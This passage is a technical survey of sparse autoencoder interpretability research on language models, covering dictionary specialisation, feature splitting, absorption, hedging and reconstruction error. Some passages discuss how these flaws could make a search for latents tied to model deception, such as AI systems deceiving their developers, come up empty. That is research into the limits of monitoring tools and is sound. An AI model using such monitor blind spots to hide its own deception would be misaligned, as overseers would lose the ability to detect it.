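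In a follow-up study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used latents to separate harmful biology prompts from harmless ones. Enriched dictionaries improved the results on every test set except the one written by humans. If the model had learned from conversations with labels for the human and the assistant, both the dictionary's training text and the test text needed those labels.

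Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a method that needs only a small sample of relevant text. They started with about 9,200 tokens of physics papers and a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B. They used a retrieval system to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a large web collection, then continued training the dictionary on that text. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by matching words, especially when they tested the dictionary on physics text in another format.

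To check whether rare concepts had gained latents, the researchers looked at which output tokens each latent's direction makes more likely. They counted a token as covered if it was among the top ten for at least one latent. The specialised dictionary covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than a dictionary that had continued training on the full web collection. In a separate experiment on short biographies, with dictionaries for a different model, specialisation raised the number of active latents from 602 to 908 without enlarging the dictionary.

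Even on specialised text, ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the rarest concepts still have little influence. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss:

L(t) = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t·Lᵢ)]

Here Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i of N, and a larger t gives the worst examples more weight. Suppose 99 common examples each have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. The average is 1.04, so fixing the rare case would lower it only slightly. With t = 10 the tilted loss is about 4.5, and nearly all of it comes from the rare example. Larger values of t improved coverage of rare tokens, but they also produced broader latents that give less precise control over a concept.

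O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained entire dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size, and had latents for concepts as narrow as infectious mononucleosis.

Continuing to train a dictionary on a narrow topic can make it worse at reconstructing general text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) report that training one on United Nations debates raised the variance it explained on that text to 85%, but lowered the variance it explained on general text from 72% to 52%. They propose leaving the first dictionary unchanged, training a small second one to predict the first's reconstruction error on the chosen text, and adding the two outputs together. For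 Qwen 2.5 7B, a second dictionary of only 1,024 latents made a large difference.

| Text | Variance explained by the first dictionary | With the second dictionary added |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

Performance on general text barely changed. This design is useful after a failed first search because the second dictionary is trained only on what the first one left out.

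Each of these methods depends on the examples the searcher supplies. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a poor initial sample can produce a dictionary that still misses relevant concepts. A searcher whose examples of deception all involve card games might get excellent latents for bluffing and none for a chatbot that hides a mistake. The amount of text also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well after training on far less text than usual, but that separate runs produce the same latents more reliably when trained on more text. A specialised dictionary trained on a small collection may therefore reconstruct activations well but contain latents that a second run wouldn't reproduce.

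### Does the latent reflect the model or the text?

If adding text about a concept produces a latent for it, the latent might describe the text and not anything the model uses. The online post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives the example of a language model that was never trained on Wikipedia. An autoencoder trained on that model's activations for Wikipedia articles would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, because it helps with reconstruction, even though nothing in the model's own training would have favored a separate direction for that style.

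The post's second example is closer to what safety researchers look for. Suppose an autoencoder learns from a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and one of its latents fires on strategic deception. The model may be using a more general feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in these games happen to cluster in one direction. Anyone who relied on the latent to detect deception would miss cases outside the games.

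*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why this can happen. Activations are transformations of the input, so they carry patterns from the input whether or not the model uses those patterns. If a model receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, its activations may trace out a curve too, even if the model processes the two numbers independently. An autoencoder is trained only on the activations, which don't show which patterns affect later computation.

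In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another language model then wrote descriptions of the latents and used them to predict where each latent fires. In many settings the predictions were about as accurate as for properly trained models, so a latent that is easy to describe is not enough to establish that the model learned the concept. The latents did differ, though. In random models they mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, whereas in trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

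The usual reply is to test the latent after finding it. A commenter on the Apollo essay suggests changing the latent's direction inside the model and checking whether the output changes as expected. *MoRFI* (2026) follows this approach when looking for the effects of fine-tuning. It treats latents only as candidate directions and keeps those whose effect on the model holds up when compared with other latents. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models. For an enriched dictionary, that would mean training a second dictionary on the same text with a randomised copy of the model. If the same latent appears in both dictionaries, the text alone could explain it.

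The Apollo essay accepts that such tests give some evidence about whether a direction has an effect, but not that they settle whether the direction is one of the model's own features. A direction that merely overlaps with a real feature could also change the output. The distinction matters a lot for reverse-engineering the model, but less for finding out whether the model represents refusal at all.

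The refusal study has a relatively reliable target because the researchers computed the direction from the chat model's own activations, not from a dictionary, and separate evidence already tied it to refusal. The similar latent in the base-model dictionary calls for more caution. Base models haven't been trained to refuse harmful instructions as the chat model has, so that latent may only indicate that a harmful request has just ended.

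The objection applies more to successful searches than to failed ones, and the online post's author says the complaint is not about missing latents. Enriching the training text with examples of a concept makes a latent for it more likely to appear, whether or not the model uses the concept. A failed search after good enrichment is therefore stronger evidence of absence than a failed search of a general dictionary, provided the added text covers the forms in which the concept would arise.

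## What happens to a concept that is split or absorbed?

Enlarging a dictionary adds latents for concepts it previously missed, but also changes how it represents the concepts it already covered. Several narrow latents may replace a broad one, or the broad latent may remain but stop firing on some of its cases. A search of a large dictionary can therefore fail to find a concept that a smaller dictionary represented with a single clear latent.

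### One latent becomes several

The San Francisco latent in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues found that the narrower latents all point in similar directions to the original. Someone who searches the largest dictionary for San Francisco as a whole may find only latents for particular aspects of the city, and has to decide whether any of them counts as a latent for San Francisco.

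Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each narrow latent's direction includes the general punctuation direction, because every comma is also a punctuation mark. The dictionary can still reconstruct the activations, but it has no latent for punctuation in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the missing category may be the one that matters for the model's behavior. In that case, a searcher who found only the narrow latents would be wrong to conclude that the model has no general concept of punctuation.

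Splitting also lowers the score of the best single latent. Suppose half the punctuation marks in a test set are commas. A perfect comma latent has a precision of 100%, because it fires only on punctuation, but a recall of 50%, because it misses the other half. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.67, so a searcher who requires 0.8 would reject it.

A searcher can detect a split by testing latents in groups. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only k latents. If its F1 score jumps when k goes from one to two, the second latent probably covers a part of the concept that the first one misses. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tried this in *A is for Absorption* on a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents. For words starting with L, the score rose by about 0.08 with the second latent and by less than 0.01 with each later one. One of the two latents responds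 to a lowercase "l" and the other to a capital "L". The researchers consider splits like this fairly harmless because both parts are easy to recognise. It is harder to predict how a dictionary might divide deception.

### How much of a larger dictionary is new?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to tell new latents from re-divided ones. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the inserted latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had the latent's information, and the combined reconstruction counts it twice. In that case, the latent replaces its counterparts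 in the smaller dictionary.

Testing every combination would take too much computation, so a latent was instead counted as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. This rule predicted the effect on the error fairly well, although dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B needed a threshold of 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had similarities of only around 0.3. Adding all 657 new latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Bussmann and colleagues estimate that, in general, when a dictionary doubles in size, about a third of the larger dictionary's latents are new. That is two-thirds of the added latents, so roughly one added latent in three represents old material in finer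 detail.

Even these figures may slightly overstate how much is new. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close match, so about 6% would count as new even without a larger dictionary.

### Latents that combine several concepts

Some of the re-divided latents resembled several old latents at once. Leask and colleagues show how this can happen, using the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each color and each shape, and would need two of them to reconstruct a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each combination, and would need only one. The second arrangement is sparser, so training favors it even if the model represents color and shape independently. A search of the larger dictionary for "blue" would find "blue square", "blue circle"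 and "blue triangle", but no latent for blue alone.

To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions. For example, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

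Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The descriptions therefore usually contained some information about the original latent. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The meta-latents also resembled latents from ordinary dictionaries about the same size as the meta-SAE's. A searcher who finds no latent for a broad concept could therefore try a smaller dictionary, or look for a component that many narrow latents share.

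Reconstruction error doesn't show whether a concept has been split or absorbed. It fell steadily across the eight dictionaries, from 2.72 in the smallest to 1.14 in the largest, but the accuracy of the best single latent on eight labelled datasets did not consistently rise or fall with size.

### How absorption creates a gap

In feature absorption, the general latent remains in the dictionary but doesn't fire on cases that a more specific latent now covers. Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length one, s for "starts with S" and w for the word "short". Ignoring any other features, the activation is s for the token "sand" and s + w for "short". The w direction never appears without s, because "short" starts with S.

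The obvious dictionary has one latent that reads and writes s, and another that reads and writes w. Both fire on "short". Now change two things. Let the first latent read s − w instead of s, and let the second write s + w instead of w. On "short", the first latent's value becomes

(s − w)·(s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0

and the second latent supplies the whole activation by itself.

| Dictionary | Token | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Reconstruction |
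|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | sand | 1 | 0 | s |
| Separate | short | 1 | 1 | s + w |
| Absorbed | sand | 1 | 0 | s |
| Absorbed | short | 0 | 1 | s + w |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens perfectly, but the second uses one active latent on "short" instead of two. This lowers the L1 penalty, so training favors the dictionary with the gap.

Chanin and colleagues prove that every step towards absorption helps. Let δ run from 0 (separate) to 1 (fully absorbed), with the first latent reading s − δw and the second writing w + δs. The reconstruction stays perfect for every δ, and the expected sum of the two latents' values is

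p_both(2 − δ) + p_S

where p_both is the probability that both features are present and p_S is the probability of "starts with S" alone. The sum falls at the constant rate p_both as δ rises, so training can move gradually from one solution to the other.

The proof doesn't require decoder directions to have length one, but many autoencoders do. In those, the absorbing latent has to fire at √2 to write s + w, which is still less than the total of 2 for separate latents. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but absorption still frees one of its k places for another latent. Tests in a small artificial model confirmed that absorption also occurs in the TopK family.

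They also tested when absorption arises, using four artificial features and a dictionary with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only with another (the general one), the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. If the general feature varied in strength, absorption was sometimes only partial. The general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in an ordinary case with both features present, and not at all when the general feature was weaker. Partial absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

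A larger dictionary has more latents for specific concepts, and each one can take over some of the cases a general latent would otherwise fire on. Bussmann and colleagues observed this in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding latent for female words no longer fired on it.

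### The first-letter experiments

Measuring absorption in real models requires a concept that the model definitely has and a way to tell when the concept is present. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and the model usually answered correctly. Labelling is easy because the spelling determines the right answer.

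The researchers recorded the activation at the word itself and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. For each letter, they chose the dictionary latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They used the probe as the ground truth for whether the activation contained information about the letter. If the probe detects the letter in a word but the latent doesn't fire, the information was available and the latent failed to detect it.

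No latent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries tested, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, matched the probes' performance. The latents had high precision but low recall when L0 was low, and high recall but low precision when L0 was high.

One dictionary had a latent that detected "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. This second latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount to the "starts with S" direction.

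The researchers then tested whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than removing any other latent did. When they first removed the probe direction from the "short" latent, setting it to zero had almost no effect. So the model was getting the first letter from a latent that anyone reading its top examples would label "short".

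To calculate an absorption rate, they first identified all the main latents for a letter, including split ones. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired. A word counted as absorbed if removing one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and that latent's direction had at least a small overlap with the probe's. The rate is

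absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe correctly identifies

Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and varied a lot between letters. In later tests on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for a dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The latents for a letter missed about half of the words a linear probe could recognise, because other latents had absorbed them.

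The original measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that the model has already copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will answer.

First letters may be an extreme case, since each letter covers thousands of words and many common words have their own latents. But the derivation applies to any general concept with frequent special cases. A dictionary might have a deception latent that fires on lies in fiction and politics but not on phishing emails, because a phishing latent includes the deception direction. The deception latent's top examples would look convincing, and someone who searched using phishing emails might never find it.

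### Feature hedging

Absorption occurs when a dictionary has latents for both the general and the specific feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that if the dictionary has room for only one, that latent instead mixes in part of the missing feature whenever the two features are correlated.

A dictionary with a single latent is enough to show why. Suppose feature f₁ appears alone with probability p₁ and together with f₂ with probability p₁₂, while f₂ never appears alone. Let the latent point at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, and ignore offsets and the sparsity penalty. Minimising the squared reconstruction error gives

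tan 2θ = 2p₁₂ / p₁

The best angle is zero only if the two features never occur together. In one of the paper's experiments, p₁ was 0.20 and p₁₂ was 0.05. The formula then predicts an f₂ component 0.24 times as large as the f₁ component, and the ratio in the trained latent was about a quarter. Features that tend not to occur together cause a similar problem, except that the latent contains a negative amount of the missing feature.

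To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents carried parts of the missing features, training the new latents should remove those parts from the old ones. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, then subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it didn't reach zero even at 65,536. In one case, adding a latent for CSS style sheets removed a component from an older latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to them.

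Making a dictionary smaller to avoid absorption increases hedging. It can also spread a missing concept thinly across the latents for related concepts, and none of their labels would mention it.

### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents and still allow too few of them to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this with artificial activations that contained an average of 11 out of 50 known features. An autoencoder trained with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. With an L0 of 18, it learned some mixed latents, but many latents were still correct. With an L0 of 5, it mixed correlated features into every latent.

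Better training wouldn't fix this, because the mixed dictionary has the lower loss at an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features at the same L0. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, the researchers started training from the correct dictionary with the L0 set to 1.8, and training moved the latents away from it. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which would lead them to reject the correct dictionary when that L0 is low.

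The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so the researchers propose an indirect test. Mixing makes the latents' directions more similar to one another, so they compute the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions and choose the L0 that minimises it. The test gave the correct L0 in the artificial data. In Gemma 2 2B, its result matched the L0 at which small groups of latents best detected known concepts. The researchers conclude that most commonly used dictionaries have too low an L0.

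The first-letter results also suggest that very sparse dictionaries are a poor choice for searching. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, average F1 scores were highest with an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. But the best L0 differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

### Matryoshka autoencoders and other remedies

The best-documented remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and train the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation without the rest. A larger group that includes the first must also reconstruct it, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

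L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αL_aux

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and L_aux is the auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the values of m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one, the first group has to represent the S in "short" without the "short" latent. The loss would then increase if the "starts with S" latent failed to fire on "short".

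The researchers compared this design with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents across a batch instead of fixing it for each token. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

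This is a large improvement with a modest drawback. The Matryoshka dictionaries also held steady or improved on almost every measure as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

This protection works only if the general latent is in an earlier group than the specific one. If both are in the same group, every reconstruction that includes one can also use the other, so nothing in the loss discourages absorption. The earliest groups tend to hold the most common concepts, so a concept that is broad but rare, such as AI systems deceiving their developers, could end up in the same late group as its special cases.

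The early groups are also small dictionaries, so hedging affects them more. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds a positive amount of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative amount. They gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss so that the two effects would partly cancel. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than both the standard and the ordinary Matryoshka design on several tests. Higher weights worked better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. They expect some hedging and absorption to remain, because one set of weights can't balance the two effects for every pair of features.

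Two papers change the training in other ways. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to a sparsity objective that treats each token separately. It adds a term that encourages the autoencoder to use the same latents consistently across a batch, and reports much less of both problems with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the co-occurrence patterns in the text that absorption depends on. This consistently reduced absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

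Matryoshka designs are still a strong choice. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders, ranks them highest at moderate L0. But the absorption rates in the table come only from tests on first-letter concepts, which are very different from the concepts that safety researchers search for. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2 and measures partial absorption by calculating how much of the probe direction comes from latents other than the main ones.

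### Searching for one latent or for a group

Whether these distortions make a search fail depends partly on whether the searcher accepts only a single latent or also a group.

| Distortion | Search for one latent | Search for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Finds fragments, each with low recall | Can recover the concept from a few fragments |
| Absorption | Finds a latent with hidden gaps, or misses it if the test examples are absorbed cases | Needs a specific latent for each gap |
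| Composed latents | Finds "blue square" but not "blue" | Can combine all the latents that include blue |
| Hedging | Finds only latents for related concepts | Finds a weak trace mixed with those concepts |
| L0 too low | Finds blurred latents | Can cancel some of the mixing, but few latents are active on each token |

A group search helps most with splitting, where two or three latents may be enough. With absorption, the group may have to be very large. If the latents for hundreds of words have absorbed their first letter, a k-sparse probe with 15 latents can't cover all the words that the first-letter latent misses. The absorbing latents are also hard to find by comparing directions, because most have a cosine similarity of only 0.05–0.15 with the probe.

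With hedging, a larger group may not help at all. In the single-latent example, the latent fires about 24% more strongly when the missing feature is present, but a stronger f₁ would have the same effect. The searcher can't tell the two apart from the latent's value alone, and so needs a wider dictionary or the full activation.

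## Which kinds of concept does a sparse autoencoder tend to leave out?

Enlarging a dictionary or changing its training text helps only if the concept has a form that a sparse autoencoder can represent. Each latent has one direction, and the sparsity penalty or the limit on active latents discourages frequent firing. To determine whether a latent fires, the encoder compares a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a threshold or with the other latents' values. This design suits a concept that the model stores as a single direction, that is absent from most tokens, and that this simple comparison can separate from other concepts, but some concepts don't meet these conditions.

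### Concepts that a single threshold can't isolate

Suppose a model has one direction for hostility, and neutral, rude and threatening texts have strengths of 0, 1 and 3 along it. A ReLU latent fires when w·x + b > 0, which covers everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can fire on both rude and threatening texts, or only on threatening ones, but never on rude ones alone. If rude and threatening texts are equally common, a latent that fires on both has an F1 score of 0.67 for rudeness. A linear probe on the activation would have the same limitation, because it also uses one flat boundary. A group search could still succeed by combining a latent for any hostility with one for threats.

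Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, work out which arrangements of concepts suit each design. They describe the encoder as two steps. A linear map turns the activation into a vector v with one entry per latent, and the activation function then replaces v with the nearest point in some permitted set S:

z = argmin ‖π − v‖², over all π in S

For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines ReLU with another projection that sets each entry to 0 or 1.

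An autoencoder's activation function determines the region of activation space in which each latent fires. ReLU and JumpReLU latents each fire on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent fires only when its value is among the k largest, so its region is wedge-shaped, which suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however many dimensions a concept occupies.

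The researchers designed an alternative, SpaDE, which gives each latent a prototype, a point wᵢ in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype and projects the result onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries add up to 1:

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Here λ controls how sparse the result is. In the hostility example, with prototypes at 0, 1 and 3 and λ = 1, an activation at 1.1 gives the latents the values (0, 1, 0), and one at 2.9 gives (0, 0, 1). The middle latent fires on rude texts but not on threats.

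The researchers first tested the designs on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. A straight line could separate some clusters from the rest, but not those close to the origin.

| Design | Where a latent fires | F1, separable cluster | F1, inseparable cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | 1.0 | At most 0.5 |
| TopK | A wedge-shaped region | Fairly low | Fairly low |
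| SpaDE | Near its prototype | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A second test used five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions in the cluster. The other designs used more latents for the more complex clusters.

The researchers then tested sparse autoencoders on trained networks. In small transformers that had learned an artificial grammar, the best SpaDE latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. In DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE had the highest F1 scores for all ten image classes tested, with perfect scores for some, including the English springer, a breed of dog. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, shows SpaDE latents for the springer's neck, paws, eyes, ears and snout. The comparison between designs is based on the F1 scores,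 not on these examples.

These results show that switching designs can expose a concept that another design obscures, but they don't measure how often this happens in a large language model. The vision dictionaries had only 200 latents, and the study considered only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a text can be both deceptive and polite. SpaDE also depends on the assumption that concepts lie at a distance from one another, and it can produce overly specialised latents.

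### Concepts that are active most of the time

A language model needs some information on nearly every token, such as the token's position in the text. A latent for this information takes up one of the k places in a TopK dictionary, or incurs the L1 penalty, on almost every token.

Dictionaries do learn some of these concepts, though often in pieces. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two latents that fired most often both tracked position in the text. One fired more strongly later in the text and was active on about 40% of tokens, and the other fired more strongly earlier and was active on about 35%. Both seemed to fire less often than they should, probably because their weaker activations were not among the k largest, which are the only ones kept.

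Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, are a by-product of training. They removed all the directions that the dense latents used from the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents seem to reflect something in the model.

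Many dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that such a pair can be the best solution, although Gao and colleagues suspected that training had failed in these cases. For a single quantity that varies along one direction, and a small L1 penalty, the ideal dictionary uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time. Otherwise it uses two opposite latents, one for high values and one for low values. A searcher might then find a latent for "late in the text" and miss its partner, which represents the rest of the concept.

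Dense latents are also hard to label. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of them, including some that track position, parts of speech, the first letter of the next word or the model's uncertainty about that word. Some pairs seemed to change meaning from text to text, so no fixed label would describe them well. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers strengthened one latent of a pair while the model wrote, and another language model judged which latent's examples the result resembled. For the most effective pairs, 2–5% of judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same document, compared with 53–80% when they came from elsewhere.

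A safety-relevant concept could plausibly be dense. For instance, if a model keeps track of which character it is playing, that information might matter throughout a conversation. Some researchers have added training penalties to remove dense latents, which could remove this kind of concept.

### Concepts that fill a plane or a curve

The circle of weekdays from the first section is the standard example of a concept with more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find it and a similar circle for months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

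A circle is a problem for anyone who wants one latent for "day of the week". Place the seven days at equal angles around the origin, as vectors d₁ to d₇. The vectors add up to zero, so for any direction w in the plane,

w·d₁ + w·d₂ + … + w·d₇ = 0

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle centred at the origin of a plane. Any direction in that plane then gives a positive reading on some days and a negative one on others. A latent that reads only this plane can fire on all seven days only if its bias is positive, and then it also fires when the text mentions no day. A latent for Thursday alone is easy to learn. The model may also have an ordinary direction outside the plane for days of the week in general, which a dictionary could find.

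In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how dictionaries represent days, years, colors, temperatures and similar concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. In the simplest case, a small fixed group of latents would span the whole curve that represents a concept, with about as many latents as the curve has dimensions. None of the five designs they trained, including Matryoshka, achieved this. The dictionaries instead spread each curve over many partly redundant latents. Among the latents for years, some fired on a particular last digit and others indicated the decade. Someone who examined these latents one at a time could easily conclude that the model has no general representation of time.

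Statistics on which latents fire together, or tend not to, worked better for grouping related latents than comparing their directions, which didn't reveal the groups. Applied to a whole dictionary, this method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, as well as one that nobody had been looking for, for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

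More recent work suggests the weekdays may not be such a good example. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation around the circle at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44–60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. If the model does have seven states, a dictionary with one latent per day describes them fairly well. Gupta and colleagues note that continuous concepts such as color may behave differently.

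Curved concepts can use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* describes a simulation in which a single curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million covered only 3 million features. But when the researchers trained autoencoders on artificial curved features that also varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped helping. They left open which case is closer to real models.

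### What the reconstruction error contains

The usual score, the share of variance explained, can make the reconstruction error look much smaller than it is. In some models, a few enormous values cause most of the variance in the activations to lie along one direction. If that direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share elsewhere ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

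In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B that left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside this direction. The effect varies a lot between models. For the published Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the unexplained share was only about twice as large outside the direction as it was overall.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the error consists of. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation:

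x − x̂ = Bx + r

Here Bx is the linear part of the error and r is the nonlinear remainder. A missing feature should contribute mainly to the linear part. If the dictionary entirely misses a feature whose unit direction f barely overlaps with other features, the resulting error is (f·x)f, which is linear in x.

The linear part made up about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. A linear probe predicted the error's size even better, explaining 70–95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

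As dictionaries grew, their total error shrank, but in the middle layers the nonlinear remainder stayed roughly constant for a given L0. Only the linear part of the error shrank, so the features that larger dictionaries gained probably came from that part. If this trend continues, enlarging a dictionary will never remove the nonlinear remainder, though allowing more active latents did reduce it.

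Engels and colleagues then trained separate new autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. This fits the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, but the difference is small. When they added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part also contains information that improves those predictions.

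Part of the error could also come from the encoder. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the usual kind of encoder can't always find the best sparse combination of latents, even when the activation determines it uniquely. Engels and colleagues therefore kept the dictionaries' directions and replaced the encoder with a slower search for a good combination. The total error fell by only 3–5%, and the nonlinear remainder barely changed.

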